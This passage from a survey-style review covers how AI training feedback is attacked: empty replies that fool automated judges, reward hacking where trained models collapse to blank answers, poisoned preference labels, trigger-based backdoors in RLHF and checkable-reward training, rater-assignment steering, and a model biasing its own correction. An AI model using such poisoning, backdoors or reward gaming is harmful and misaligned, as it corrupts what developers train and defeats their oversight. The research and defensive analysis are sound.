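Voting alone is unreliable because it favors whichever verdict the judge already tends to give on a question. This makes occasional mistakes rarer but frequent ones more common. If each verdict independently has a 70% chance of accepting an empty reply, the majority of five verdicts accepts it about 84% of the time. If the chance is 30%, the majority accepts it about 16% of the time.

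### Training a judge to reject empty replies

Zhao and colleagues propose repairing the judge by adding to its training data. They took 20,000 questions from an existing collection of 160,000 graded responses and had GPT-4o mini write a step-by-step solution to each. They kept only the first sentence of each solution, which usually restates the task, and labelled it a failure. They trained two Qwen2.5 models on all 180,000 examples. None of the ten test inputs appeared among the new examples.

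The resulting judges, Master-RM 7B and 32B, accepted almost none of the test inputs, and they agreed with human graders about as well as the best of the other judges did. The truncated answers account for only part of the improvement. Multi-sub RM, which started from the same 7B model and was trained only on the original 160,000 examples, had an average false acceptance rate of 1.1%, compared with 12.6% for the model before training. Adding the truncated answers mainly helped with the inputs that Multi-sub RM still often accepted, reducing the highest rate from 11.5% to 2.9%.

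Zhao and colleagues tested the repaired judges on fixed inputs and did not report a new training run with either as the reward. They showed that blocking known master keys would not be enough. They searched 1.5 million short texts for ones similar in meaning to three known keys and quickly found new inputs that fooled GPT-4o.

### Inputs a model could find by accident

In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) searched for further failures without starting from known examples. Their program gives a language model a question and a cue to begin the solution, follows the model's most probable continuations for up to seven tokens, and keeps those that change a judge's verdict from no to yes. A model in training could plausibly write such text by chance, since a similar model assigns it a high probability.

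When these inputs replaced the whole response, at least one input worked on each of more than 90% of the questions in 22 of 24 combinations of judge and question set. This measure describes the worst case. In one combination, it covered 936 inputs, and the best single input worked on only 32.7% of the questions. By the same measure, a Master-RM judge failed on 2% to 10% of the questions, compared with almost none for the original ten inputs. In a more realistic test, the researchers added the inputs to the end of a wrong solution. The Master-RM judge accepted none of these responses, while another judge, Omni-Judge, failed on 58.1% of the questions.

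The repair therefore generalised well beyond its training examples, though not completely. The search used other models, and its results were then tested on Master-RM, so a search aimed directly at Master-RM might find more failures.

Li and colleagues also ran the experiment that the earlier work lacked, though with a different judge. They trained a small Qwen2.5 model on mathematics problems ten times with an ordinary Qwen3 30B judge and ten times with a version trained to reject the inputs they had found. The model received no attack text in either case. Five of the ten runs with the ordinary judge collapsed, defined as at least 200 false acceptances among 8,000 responses. None of the runs with the hardened judge collapsed, and their median number of false acceptances was 40, compared with 168 for the ordinary judge. On a second set of problems, three runs collapsed with the ordinary judge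 and none with the hardened one.

Across both sets, 88% of the ordinary judge's false acceptances were completely blank responses. The hardened judge rejected nearly all of these, although its training had focused on other inputs. Three runs that trained a larger 7B model with the ordinary judge each produced between 96 and 191 false acceptances, below the threshold for collapse. This fits the incentive described above, since a model that solves more problems gains less from blank responses.

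Tests on fixed inputs can also be badly misleading. General-Verifier accepted the inputs from the search for fewer than 4% of the questions, but all five runs that used it as the reward collapsed. No list of suspicious inputs would have revealed that, when a response broke off before reaching an answer, the verifier supplied an answer in its own reasoning and then approved it.

Hardening also has to be repeated as new attacks are found. A second search, which differed only in its random choice of practice questions, found 3,954 new inputs. The hardened Qwen3 judge's false-acceptance rate was about 10% on these, compared with 0.4% on the inputs held back from the first search. Filtering out inputs with special formatting markers or telltale words works only for some judges. It cut Omni-Judge's rate from 30.4% to 1.4%, but Qwen3 30B still failed 94.5% of the time because ordinary text also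 fooled it.

Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that had tested defences against such learnable errors during training, each on one task or a few models. Qwen models also appear in 44 of the 46 training studies they reviewed. The evidence that hardening works is therefore encouraging but narrow.

### Attacks that need an attacker

The optimised attacks in the survey by Al Masoud and colleagues are a different threat. In one of them, the attacker controls one of several responses that a judge compares. A program repeatedly adjusts text inside that response until the judge prefers the response wherever it appears in the list. This worked in 89% to 99% of cases on average against open models, compared with about 40% for the best handwritten attack. Text optimised on a small open model also worked against GPT-4 in 79% of cases, so the attacker does not need access to the target. Li and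 colleagues argue that a model in training would not produce such text naturally. The danger is in places where strangers submit work to a judge, such as leaderboards, automated grading and search rankings.

An attacker can also hide a real error in a plausible argument. *Learning Strategies To Break Judges* (Shabadi, Naik and colleagues, 2026) tested this with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. One agent inserted logical errors into correct mathematical proofs, a second confirmed that each error was real, and a judge that didn't know about the change listed every flaw it could find. The first agent learned from each result. Another agent then condensed all the attempts into general advice, which the researchers tested on new proofs. Because these judges look for errors, their failures are false negatives, but they have the same effect of letting a wrong proof pass.

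With the advice, inserted errors were 1.5 times as likely to escape GPT-5.6 Sol and 3.5 times as likely to escape Claude Opus 5. The judges were good at noticing contradictions, sign errors and false statements about familiar objects. They more often missed a flawed justification for a believable conclusion, especially in research-level work. The researchers then gave some of the missed errors to the same models at their highest reasoning settings. GPT-5.6 Sol still missed about half of its set. Claude Opus 5 missed all of its set, which contained only errors that three earlier reviews had missed. Because these errors were designed to escape, the results give little evidence of how often the judges miss natural mistakes. A model rewarded by such a judge would receive similar feedback about what passes, so it might learn some of the same habits without an attacker, but the study did not test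 this.

Defences against deliberate attacks are still weak. In the survey by Al Masoud and colleagues, three methods for detecting optimised text missed between 40% and 100% of the attacks. In another study, committees of seven judges built on different models did better, cutting the success rate of attacks that plant instructions in the judged text to between 10% and 19%. Committees help less when their judges make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models made such similar mistakes that their verdicts were worth only about two independent votes.

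## Poisoned human feedback in training

Some qualities of a response, such as whether an explanation is clear or a refusal is reasonable, can't be checked against a reference answer. Developers therefore still ask people to check responses by comparing two and choosing the better one. An attacker who supplies some of these comparisons is one of the checkers, and so doesn't have to find a blind spot in the checking.

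### How a false label moves the reward

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns comparisons into scores. If two responses to the same request have the scores *r*(A) and *r*(B), the probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))).

Only the gap between the scores matters. A gap of 0 means that raters split evenly, and a gap of 2.20 means that 90% of them prefer A. Training searches for the scores that make the collected labels most probable, by minimising a loss for each label:

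loss = −log P(preferred response beats rejected response).

The lower the probability that the reward model gave to a label, the larger the loss. Each label pushes the gap between the two responses' scores towards the response it favours, with a strength equal to the probability that the reward model gave to the opposite label.

Suppose honest raters prefer A 90% of the time. When the gap between the scores for A and B is 2.20, each label for A raises the gap by 0.1 and each label for B lowers it by 0.9. In 100 labels, the 90 for A raise it by 9 in total and the 10 for B lower it by 9, so training settles at that gap.

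Now suppose 20% of the labels flip at random. The observed share for A becomes 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%. At the old gap, per 100 labels, the 74 for A push the gap up by a total of 7.4, while the other 26 push it down by 23.4. The gap shrinks until the two sides balance at log(0.74/0.26) = 1.05. The reward model still scores A higher, but by less than half the original margin.

Random flips at a rate below one half can't make B win, because they only move A's observed share towards 50%. Here they reduce it from 90% to 74%. The same holds for DPO, which uses this loss with the language model's own probabilities in place of the scores.

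### Why the number of false labels can matter more than their share

An attacker can do more damage by concentrating false labels on one subject than by spreading them at random. In a dataset of 10,000 labels, 100 random flips reduce the gap in the example only from 2.20 to 2.11. If the attacker instead puts all 100 hostile labels on a subject with only 20 honest ones, they make up 83% of the labels on that subject. With the honest labels split 18 to 2 in favor of A, A now has 18 votes out of 120, and the gap falls from 2.20 to −1.73. The reward model then prefers B with 85% confidence, and a test on randomly chosen comparisons would probably miss the change.

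Collecting more honest labels on other subjects does little to help. In a dataset of a million labels, the hostile share would be only 0.01% overall but still 83% on the target subject. The remedy is more honest labels on the same subject, and this example needs another 105 to bring A back to a tie. An attacker therefore does best by targeting subjects that few honest raters see. The example is simplified because it treats the subject in isolation. Real models use the same weights for every subject, so honest labels elsewhere may weaken the false lesson or occasionally help it spread.

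Theory supports a less alarming view of attackers with broader aims. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) gives bounds on how many comparisons an attacker must add to bring a model's overall behaviour close to a chosen target. The bounds depend on the size of the existing dataset and on how far the target conflicts with it, even though the attacker is assumed to know the whole training setup and be able to construct any comparison. Changing a model's overall behaviour means working against all the honest data, rather than only the part that bears on a narrow aim.

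### What an ordinary user can teach a model

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, tested whether an ordinary user's prompts and ratings are enough to teach a model something false.

The attacker words requests so that the model sometimes states a falsehood and sometimes doesn't, then gives a thumbs-up when it does. The responses need to vary because the attacker can't reward a statement the model never makes, and rewarding one it always makes would teach it very little. OpenAI's GPT-5 produced the unwanted statement in 43% of attempts, and two open models with 7 billion weights did so in 47% and 68%.

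For the main experiments, the researchers trained Zephyr 7B, one of the open models, with KTO, which learns from thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings of single responses instead of comparisons between two. In the standard setup, 200 of the 2,000 training examples were poisoned and the rest came from an ordinary feedback dataset. The researchers then questioned the model without using the attacker's wording, usually by asking it to choose between a true and a false statement.

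| What the attacker wanted | Type of test | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in an invented animal | Choice of two statements | 5% | 51% to 65% |
| False financial news | Choice of two statements | 34% | 81% |
| False financial news, 100 poisoned examples with 10,000 clean ones | Choice of two statements | 34% | 73% |
| Insecure code | Choice of two programs | Not reported | 53% |
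| Insecure code | Writing a program | Not reported | 60% |

The higher figure for the invented animal comes from a version in which the attacker's requests more closely resembled the later test question. Scores on a short test of general knowledge barely changed, so a developer who checked only overall ability would have seen nothing wrong. Hillel and colleagues also varied the amounts of clean and poisoned data and found that success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, as the arithmetic above would suggest. They attribute this to the poisoned examples all pushing the model in the same direction, while most of the clean ones are unrelated to the subject and don't counteract them.

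A model that guesses between two options picks the false one half the time, so a rate of 51% means the model has become unsure, not that it has adopted the belief. Zephyr was also already a poor judge of the news stories, with a starting rate of 34%.

The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words, except with insecure code, perhaps because the model already knew how to write it and only had to do so more often. For the invented animal and the false news, the model still fell back on its earlier knowledge after training on up to 5,000 examples, even when 40% of them were poisoned. In a preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, it repeated the falsehood in only 16% of its answers. An attacker with direct access to the training data got it to do so in 93% of open answers under the standard setup.

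DPO also reduced the effect. Hillel and colleagues call the result comparable to KTO's, but report only 11% for choosing the false statement and 5% for open answers. They did not test a deployed service. Companies do train on user ratings, as the 2025 rollback of a GPT-4o update showed, but the researchers built their own rating logs, so the experiments leave out any spam filters, rate limits or reviews that a provider might use. The evidence shows that ratings alone can change what a small model treats as true, but not that one user could make a commercial chatbot repeat a lie.

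### Choosing which labels to flip

An attacker with access to the dataset itself can do much more damage with the same number of flips. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) compared random and targeted flips in the same collection of about 102,000 comparisons, most of which concern safety. They used a tool that breaks a reward model's internal activity into recognisable features, such as one for harmful or discriminatory content, to rank the comparisons by how strongly each one teaches safe behaviour. They then flipped the top-ranked ones and trained a new reward model with 1 billion weights.

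| Labels flipped | Safety score, random flips | Safety score, targeted flips | Chat score, targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 92.3 | 89.4 |
| 0.5% | 93.2 | 83.1 | 89.1 |
| 1% | 91.9 | 79.7 | 89.1 |
| 2.5% | 92.0 | 78.1 | 87.7 |
| 5% | 92.8 | 71.8 | 91.3 |

Random flips had almost no effect on safety, while about 500 targeted ones lowered the safety score by nine points and left the ability to judge ordinary conversation intact. A cruder attack, which chose the comparisons by their reward scores alone, also damaged safety, but at 5% it lowered the chat score to 57.5, which any developer would notice. The targeted attack requires the full dataset and a reward model trained on it, so it is more relevant to the threat from a malicious insider or data supplier than from a single rater. The same ranking can also help a defender. When Shi and colleagues deleted the lowest-ranked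 4% of comparisons, the safety score rose from 92.3 to 94.2.

In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) asked how few flipped labels an attack could need. Their answer starts from the fact that, under this loss, flipping a label has the same effect at every point in training. At a gap of 2.20, a label for A pushes the gap up by 0.1 and the flipped label pushes it down by 0.9, a total change of 1. At a gap of 0, the push goes from 0.5 up to 0.5 down, also a change of 1. An attacker can therefore calculate the effect of a flip in advance.

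In a full model, the effect of each flip also has a direction, which depends on how the two responses differ. The attacker must find the smallest set of flips whose effects add up to the desired change. This problem is very hard to solve exactly, but the researchers give two practical methods that find good solutions under certain conditions. Each flip can move the training signal only by a limited amount, so the defender is guaranteed that an attacker with a given number of flips cannot reach a target that is far enough away.

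These results are exact only for log-linear models, in which training adjusts the weights on a fixed set of features. Training a large language model also changes the features, so the effect of a flip varies and the attacker's plan becomes less reliable.

### Backdoors in preferences and in checkable tasks

The attacks so far change what a model does for everyone, while a backdoor affects only requests that contain a particular cue. *GREAT* (2025), by Dutta, Xu and colleagues, recounts the first well-known backdoor attack on RLHF, in which Rando and Tramèr added a rare word to some requests and reversed the labels so that harmful responses were marked as preferred. Adding that word to any request could then produce a harmful answer. Another early attack, RLHFPoison, reversed labels to make a model write much longer answers. PoisonBench later provided a standard test for comparing how vulnerable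 models are to preference poisoning. According to Dutta and colleagues, poisoning 1% to 5% of the data was enough in this earlier work.

A rare word is easy to filter out and almost never occurs by chance. Dutta and colleagues replaced it with a category of requests, those that combine violent intent with an angry tone. The poisoned examples covered a wide range of angry phrasing, and the tests used phrasing the model had never seen.

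After training on 1% poisoned data, Llama 3.1 8B with the angry-cue backdoor gave harmful answers to 71.7% of violent requests in new angry phrasing. A model with the rare-word backdoor gave harmful answers to 47.8% of the same requests, although none contained the word. Much of the harm in this test therefore does not depend on having learned the angry cue, and the new method's advantage is about 24 percentage points. For ordinary requests, the rate of harmful answers was about 24% with either backdoor.

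The researchers also tried six existing defences on a smaller model with 10% poisoned data, where the harmful rate was 75.8%. Five of them left the rate above 70%. The best, which blends the weights of several models, lowered it to 53.2%. A language model that inspected the training data found more of the poisoned data when it was told what kind of cue to look for, but a defender would rarely know that.

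Training on checkable answers can also be poisoned. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor without altering the checker or giving it any false reference answers. Their poisoned tasks combine a mathematics, science or programming problem with a harmful request, so that a model that refuses the request also loses the reward for the problem. The checker grades the final answer correctly, but the lost reward trains the model not to refuse.

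With 200 such tasks, about 2% of the training data, Llama 3 8B's rate of harmful answers when the cue was present rose from 9.0% to 75.7%. The other four models in the main experiment ended between 64% and 74% after training on mathematics. They still learned the mathematics about as well as models trained on clean data. Two hundred poisoned tasks also worked about equally well in training sets of different sizes, which is further evidence that the number of poisoned tasks matters more than their share of the data.

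Guo and colleagues compared this attack with backdoors planted through imitation of example answers and through RLHF. In imitation training, about 50 poisoned examples had the same effect, but defences designed for backdoors lowered the rate of harmful responses from 78.8% to between 23.5% and 28.5%. The same defences left the rate at 57% to 61% for the backdoor planted through checkable rewards. RLHF was the hardest to backdoor, because the attacker has to corrupt the reward model first and only a weak signal reaches the language model. The main weakness of the new attack is its cue, a long set of instructions that a filter could recognise more easily than a single word.

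It isn't clear which way of learning from preferences is safest. Dutta and colleagues found DPO slightly easier to poison than RLHF with a separate reward model. The analysis by Nika and colleagues suggests that DPO stays closer to the starting model when the attacker's target is far from it, and Hillel and colleagues found DPO more resistant than KTO in their experiments. These studies differ in the attacker's aim and access, so a developer can't treat the choice of algorithm as a defence.

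### Defences that allow for wrong labels

The oldest defence assumes that raters make honest mistakes. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, suppose that every label has the same chance ε of being flipped, that this chance is below one half and that the developer knows it. Their method, called robust DPO or rDPO, changes the loss to

[(1 − ε) × loss(label as given) − ε × loss(label reversed)] / (1 − 2ε).

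The subtraction cancels the average effect of the flips. In the first example, where raters appear to prefer A 74% of the time and ε is 0.2, the corrected share is (0.74 − 0.20)/0.60 = 90%, and the gap returns to 2.20. However, the developer needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels for the same precision, or 2.8 times as many in this case.

rDPO works well when its assumption holds. Chowdhury and colleagues trained a small model to write positive film reviews and flipped 40% of the labels at random. With rDPO, the model reached an average reward of 0.99, the same as with clean labels, compared with 0.88 for ordinary DPO. An alternative that makes the model less certain of every label reached 0.83.

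Concentrated poison breaks the assumption. In the example with 100 hostile labels among 10,000, the overall rate of false labels is 1%, so the developer would set ε to 0.01. On the target subject, rDPO then changes A's share from 15% to 14.3% and the gap from −1.73 to −1.79, which makes the damage slightly worse. Chowdhury and colleagues explain that when a label is false, rDPO pushes harder in the wrong direction than ordinary DPO does, and that it performs better overall only because true labels outnumber false ones. True labels are the minority on the target subject, so rDPO loses that advantage there.

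*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) proposes estimating the chance of a flip separately for each example. If the estimate for a label is above one half, training can use the reversed label instead. This could undo even poison concentrated in one subject, if the estimates are right. But where most of the labels are hostile, the few honest ones may look like the mistakes. The estimates then need support from outside the poisoned subject, such as a trusted set of labels or what the model learned earlier.

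Another approach limits the damage without trying to identify the false labels. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026), Yang, Xu and Lai use their finding that a flip's effect is predictable. If the attacker can flip at most *K* labels, the developer removes the *K* comparisons whose flips would do the most damage, or gives them less weight. This comes with a guarantee against any choice of *K* flips, but again only for log-linear models.

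The researchers tested the method on 160,000 comparisons with 30% of the labels flipped, which they describe as a stress test, not a realistic rate. They measured how far each model's choices deviated from those of a model trained on clean labels. When the attacker had flipped the most influential labels, removing these comparisons cut the deviation from 0.155 to 0.018. When the attacker had chosen flips to reach a specific target, removal improved only 9% on a standard penalty for moving too far from the starting model. With fewer flips, the loss of good data could outweigh the benefit of removing comparisons.

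The guarantee also does not mean that the developer will remove the hostile labels. In the example with 100 hostile labels, the developer would remove the 100 most influential comparisons out of 10,000, whether or not those are the hostile ones. If the developer underestimates *K*, the guarantee does not hold.

Corruption-robust offline RLHF similarly assumes that an attacker may have changed any part of a fixed dataset, up to a known fraction. Such methods typically work out a range of rewards for each response that fit the data after allowing for that much corruption. They then train the model to do well even if the lowest plausible rewards are the true ones. On a subject with plenty of honest labels, 1% corruption leaves the range narrow. But in the example with 10,000 labels, a 1% allowance means that any 100 of them may be false. On the subject with 20 honest labels and 100 hostile ones,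 the data could then fit either a clear win for A or a clear win for B. At best, the method keeps the model's earlier behaviour because the data don't show which response is better. That is much better than learning the false lesson, but it also prevents the model from learning a true one.

These defences all treat labels as separate pieces of evidence, although 100 labels from one person represent one opinion. A cap on each contributor's influence addresses this. If the 100 hostile labels come from one account and the developer counts at most five labels per account on a subject, A has 18 votes out of 25, the gap is 0.94, and the reward model prefers A again. In the experiments with ordinary users, the attacker needed a hundred or more ratings, so such a cap would stop a single account. An attacker with 20 accounts can still supply all 100 labels, so the cap's effectiveness depends on how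 well the developer can detect accounts that belong to the same person. Caps also discard honest labels, which is a problem on specialised subjects where a few experts supply most of them.

Strategyproof aggregation addresses the incentive to lie by combining judgments so that no participant can get a result they prefer by misreporting their opinion. Suppose five raters would honestly score a response 2, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The average is 6.4, and the first rater can pull it down to 6.0 by reporting 0. The median, or middle score, is 7 whether this rater reports 2 or 0. The median is strategyproof if each rater wants the result to be as close as possible to their honest score.

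However, a strategyproof rule protects only against exaggeration. If 100 of the 120 raters on a subject are hostile, they decide the median even if they sincerely report the outcome they want. The rule also does not prevent an organiser from steering the result by choosing which honest people judge which responses.

Only the cap puts A back in the lead in the concentrated example, and only while the attacker has few accounts. The other defences lack independent evidence about the target subject. A developer can get this evidence by counting how many separate people support each lesson, and by collecting extra labels from trusted raters wherever a few accounts dominate the feedback. Safety filters that retrain on reported attacks have the same weakness.

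### What a developer would lose without user feedback

A developer could avoid poisoned ratings by relying on AI judges instead of users. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend found evidence that this would throw away useful corrections (*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, 2026). They took conversations in which a user had complained about an answer or corrected it, and kept only complaints that should apply to anyone asking the same question. A model then revised each answer, once with the user's comment and once without it.

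With the comment, Google's Gemini 3 Flash fixed the problem in 89% of cases, up from 70% without it. The smaller Qwen3 8B improved from 26% to 53%. The results were similar in a controlled test, where the researchers inserted known errors into good answers. Feedback raised the share of these errors that Gemini fixed from 86.3% to 95.6%, and the share that Qwen fixed from 42.7% to 77.9%.

They then showed both revisions to a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and asked it to judge which was better. They looked at the cases where only the revision with feedback had fixed the problem, so that the right choice was clear. In the real conversations, the judge chose that revision in 34% of cases for Gemini's revisions and 54% for Qwen's. In the remaining cases it preferred the other revision or called a tie. The judge did better on the inserted errors, choosing the fixed revision in 54.6% of cases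 for Gemini and 80.9% for Qwen.

A further test suggests that this is because a model has trouble recognising a correction when it doesn't know what is wrong with the answer. Gemini 3 Flash was 15.5 percentage points less accurate as a judge on errors it could not fix without help than on errors it could. User comments are most useful for the errors a model can't fix alone.

The figures for real conversations are less certain than those for inserted errors. An AI model judged whether each problem had been fixed, and its judgements agreed well with human ones on the inserted errors but only weakly on the real conversations. It checked each revision against the user's comment, which may favour revisions written with access to that comment. Don-Yehiya and colleagues studied written comments used to revise a single answer, whereas a thumbs-up or thumbs-down used in training carries much less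 information.

Even so, the results complicate the obvious defence of having an AI judge screen user feedback and discard whatever it disagrees with. The judge would probably catch many crude falsehoods, but it would also tend to reject true corrections of the model's own blind spots. An attacker who wants to keep the model from learning something true would then need to do little.

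## Steering the standard while every judgment stays honest

The defences against poisoned feedback check for false labels or for accounts that supply too many of them. They don't help if every rater is sincere but someone else controls what the raters see. The labels are then true and the training works as designed, but the system still learns something its developers did not want.

### Choosing who judges what

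In an example from Liu and colleagues, Alice and Bob each judge one response, and the organiser wants "unsafe" verdicts. Who judges which response can matter a lot. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose past judgments suggest that Alice calls 60% of health responses and 20% of political ones unsafe, while Bob calls 30% and 50% unsafe. If Alice judges politics and Bob judges health, the organiser can expect 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5 unsafe verdicts. Swapping their tasks raises this to 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1.

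Liu and colleagues call this feedback gerrymandering, after the practice of redrawing electoral districts to change who wins. Their organiser must follow rules that seem to guarantee fairness. Every judge keeps the same workload, and every item keeps the same number of judges (its panel size). In the designs with group quotas, every item also keeps the same number of judges from each demographic group, so Alice and Bob can swap tasks only if they belong to the same group.

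These rules block some crude methods. If Alice were ten points stricter about everything, she would add the same 0.1 to the expected total under either assignment, because she judges one response in both. The organiser can't exploit her general strictness without giving her more work. But the organiser can still exploit differences in what people are strict about, which workload counts and panel sizes don't measure.

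A small panel can reverse a large majority. If 22 of 27 people would call a response safe, an organiser can put the other five on a nine-person panel, where they outvote the remaining four. Steering many items at once is harder because each person can judge only a few, but Liu and colleagues prove that it is sometimes possible. They construct a group of 27 people who each rank three options. If everyone compared all three pairs of options, each pair would have a 15-to-12 majority. When each person judges only one pair and each pair gets nine judgments, the organiser can produce any combination of majorities, including the reverse of all three, by choosing who judges which pair.

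That group is a worst case, and the organiser needs to know everyone's opinions. To test a more realistic organiser, the researchers used existing datasets in which many people had judged the same items, and revealed only the judgments that an assignment selected. The organiser's program had people's past judgments but not their current ones. It predicted how a typical person would judge each new item, then adjusted the prediction for each participant according to how they had differed from the typical person on similar items. It then chose the assignment with the highest predicted total of unsafe verdicts.

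A small language model was then trained on the selected people's real judgments to flag unsafe chatbot responses. The model had no information about who made each judgment. The table compares its flags on new responses with the average for six assignments that followed the same rules but ignored past judgments.

| Design | People | Judgments used in training | Change in "unsafe" flags, percentage points | 95% interval |
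|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller dataset, first split | 104 | 312 | +63.1 | 48.5 to 76.7 |
| Smaller dataset, second split | 104 | 312 | +5.0 | 0.1 to 12.7 |
| Larger dataset, fewer items | 144 | 432 | +8.9 | 5.0 to 13.1 |
| Larger dataset, more items | 144 | 1,296 | +6.1 | −2.6 to 14.1 |

Flags rose in all four designs, but the last interval includes zero and the second barely excludes it. The large difference between the two splits of the smaller dataset probably reflects the flag threshold more than the strength of the steering. In a later test that steered models towards both higher and lower scores, the scores moved at least as far in the second split as in the first, but fewer of them crossed the threshold. Another language model, Mistral 7B, showed the same contrast, with increases of 37.0 and 2.4 points.

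The result for the last design also depends on which neutral assignments are used for comparison. Against the first two tried, the steered model flagged 5.5 points *fewer* responses. Nearly all of the difference from the later figure came from the choice of neutral assignments. Models trained on different neutral assignments in this design disagreed on 13% of their decisions. With only three judges per response, which judges are assigned can matter a great deal even when nobody is steering, which makes deliberate steering harder to prove.

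The evidence is clearer in a second dataset, where 48 people rated how hazardous the traffic looked in short road videos. Depending on its direction, steering raised a model's average rating of new videos by 3.6 points on a 100-point scale or lowered it by 3.5. The share of videos it flagged as highly hazardous rose by 12.5 percentage points or fell by 9.5.

The researchers then shuffled which video each past judgment referred to, while preserving how strict each person was overall. This eliminated the 7.0-point gap between the models steered up and down. The organiser's influence therefore came from knowing what each person was strict about. The amount of personal history also matters. In the first split of the safety data, linking 100 past judgments to each person instead of 10 raised the share of flagged responses by 49 points. The checker, which looks for unsafe responses, had a 48-point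 rise in its false positive rate and a 51-point fall in its false negative rate.

One defence is to let a rule that ignores past judgments make some of the assignments. In the video task, such a rule made 432 of the 864 assignments and the organiser chose the rest. Everyone still did the same amount of work, but the gap between the two steered models fell from 7.0 to 2.8 points, and from 9.0 to 3.5 with another image model.

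Reservation helps partly because half of the training judgments now come from people the organiser did not select. The reserved assignments also use up places that the organiser would have wanted. The organiser can't give Alice the health response if the rule has already filled her workload with political responses or filled the health panel with other people. An organiser who could rerun the rule until it gave a convenient result would regain some of this influence, so someone else should control the rule.

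Liu and colleagues also tried fixing how many items of each type a person judges. This reduced the gap on the videos to 5.0 points, compared with 6.5 to 7.4 when the item groups were arbitrary. It did not help on the safety data, where the estimated gaps were slightly larger. Such quotas work only if the groups match the subjects on which people disagree. An organiser without access to individual histories could not steer in this way at all, but also could not match people to items they know about.

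### Choosing what raters compare

Preference feedback depends on which responses people judge, and in RLHF those responses often come from the model being trained. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) shows how this allows a model to influence its own correction. Suppose a model's good answers promote a certain brand and its poor answers do not. Raters choose the good answers for their quality, but the label records only which answer they chose. The reward model therefore learns to favour the brand as well as the quality, and training reinforces both. Raters rarely compare equally good answers with and without the brand, which would separate the effect of the brand from that of quality.

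The researchers deliberately built this link into a version of Qwen2.5 7B. When a request contained a certain common phrase, the model wrote either a helpful answer that kept mentioning AI or a poor answer that did not. GPT-4.1 ranked four answers to each of 5,120 requests by helpfulness and harmlessness, and the best and worst answers to each request formed a training pair. In 41.2% of the pairs, only the best answer mentioned AI, while in 0.1% only the worst answer did.

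When two answers differed in little else, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without the word 79% of the time, so it did not favour the word itself. Human raters made the same kind of choice as GPT-4.1. Twenty people picked the best and worst answers to 1,000 requests. In 36.1% of cases the best answer mentioned AI and the worst did not, and in 1.3% the reverse was true.

Before training, 19% of the model's answers to a set of test requests mentioned AI. After training with either DPO or PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, nearly all of them did. Best-of-16 selection, in which the model writes 16 answers and the system delivers the one with the highest reward, raised the rate from 20% to 60% without changing the model's weights. It also amplified nine other biases, including sexism, brand promotion and self-preservation.

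Selection has such a strong effect because, if the biased answers are always better, the system delivers an unbiased answer only when it has no biased one to choose from. In a version of the model that needed no special phrase, 45.4% of single answers were biased. Two answers would then both be unbiased 30% of the time (0.546²), so the system should deliver a biased answer 70% of the time with two answers and 91% of the time with four. The measured rates were somewhat lower, at 65.0% and 81.6%, presumably because some unbiased answers were better than the biased ones. With 16 answers, the measured rate reached 97.2%.

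As a control, Hahm and colleagues trained a model whose biased and unbiased answers were about equally good, and selection did not increase the bias. When the biased answers were only slightly better, the bias still rose from 11.0% to 33.2%.

Replacing the reward model did not solve the problem. Four outside reward models gave higher scores to answers without the word when the content was otherwise similar. Using them to select among this model's answers still amplified the bias, because they could only pick from what the model wrote, and its biased answers were better.

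The biased comparisons can also affect other models. The researchers used them to train reward models for two language models that had no link between quality and bias. Training raised the share of answers that mentioned AI from 10.0% to 21.4% in one and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other. A developer who reuses preference data may pick up a bias from the model that wrote the answers. When the researchers mixed such comparisons into an ordinary dataset, a 5% share was enough for best-of-*N* selection to amplify the bias about as much as it had with the original data.

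None of the available fixes reduced the bias without lowering quality. InfoRM and RRM, two reward models designed to resist irrelevant features, kept the bias rate to at most 59% and 67%, respectively. But the models trained with them scored only 64% and 70% against the starting model, counting a win as one and a tie as a half. A third design, WARM, produced a model that scored over 90%, but all of its answers were biased.

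Collecting new comparisons after each round of training did not help until the fifth round. By then nearly all of the new answers were biased, so in most new pairs both answers had the bias, and comparing them did not further reinforce it. Quality also improved more slowly in that round.

Hahm and colleagues propose a detector that flags requests whose answers form two distinct groups with different rewards. Its rate of false positives, meaning flagged requests that don't bring out the bias, was 56%, which is too high for practical use.

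The developer could more directly supply the missing comparisons, for example by having another model write good answers without the bias, but would need to know which bias to remove. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests collecting more detailed feedback than just a choice between answers. If raters could mark an answer as "better, but it advertises", the developer would have a reason to look for the link.

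It is unclear whether ordinary training produces such links strongly enough to matter. But the experiments show that whoever supplies a starting model could build one in, and that careful, honest raters would then strengthen it.

### Rewarding right answers from a hostile source

Checking answers against known results avoids the ambiguity of a preference label, but it usually doesn't account for how the model got the answer. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (November 2026), Lai, Carlini and colleagues exploited this without changing the questions, the rewards or the reinforcement learning algorithm.

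Their attacker acts earlier, while the model is learning to imitate example answers. In a few poisoned examples, an assistant sends the user's question to a server run by the attacker and uses the reply. After this stage, the model consults the server for at most 0.2% of questions, so a test at that point would probably find nothing.

The developers then reward the model for correct answers, which the server returns. The model earns more reward by consulting the server than by attempting the answers itself, so training strengthens the habit. The same incentive applied to the empty replies that fooled automated judges, but here the checker makes no mistakes.

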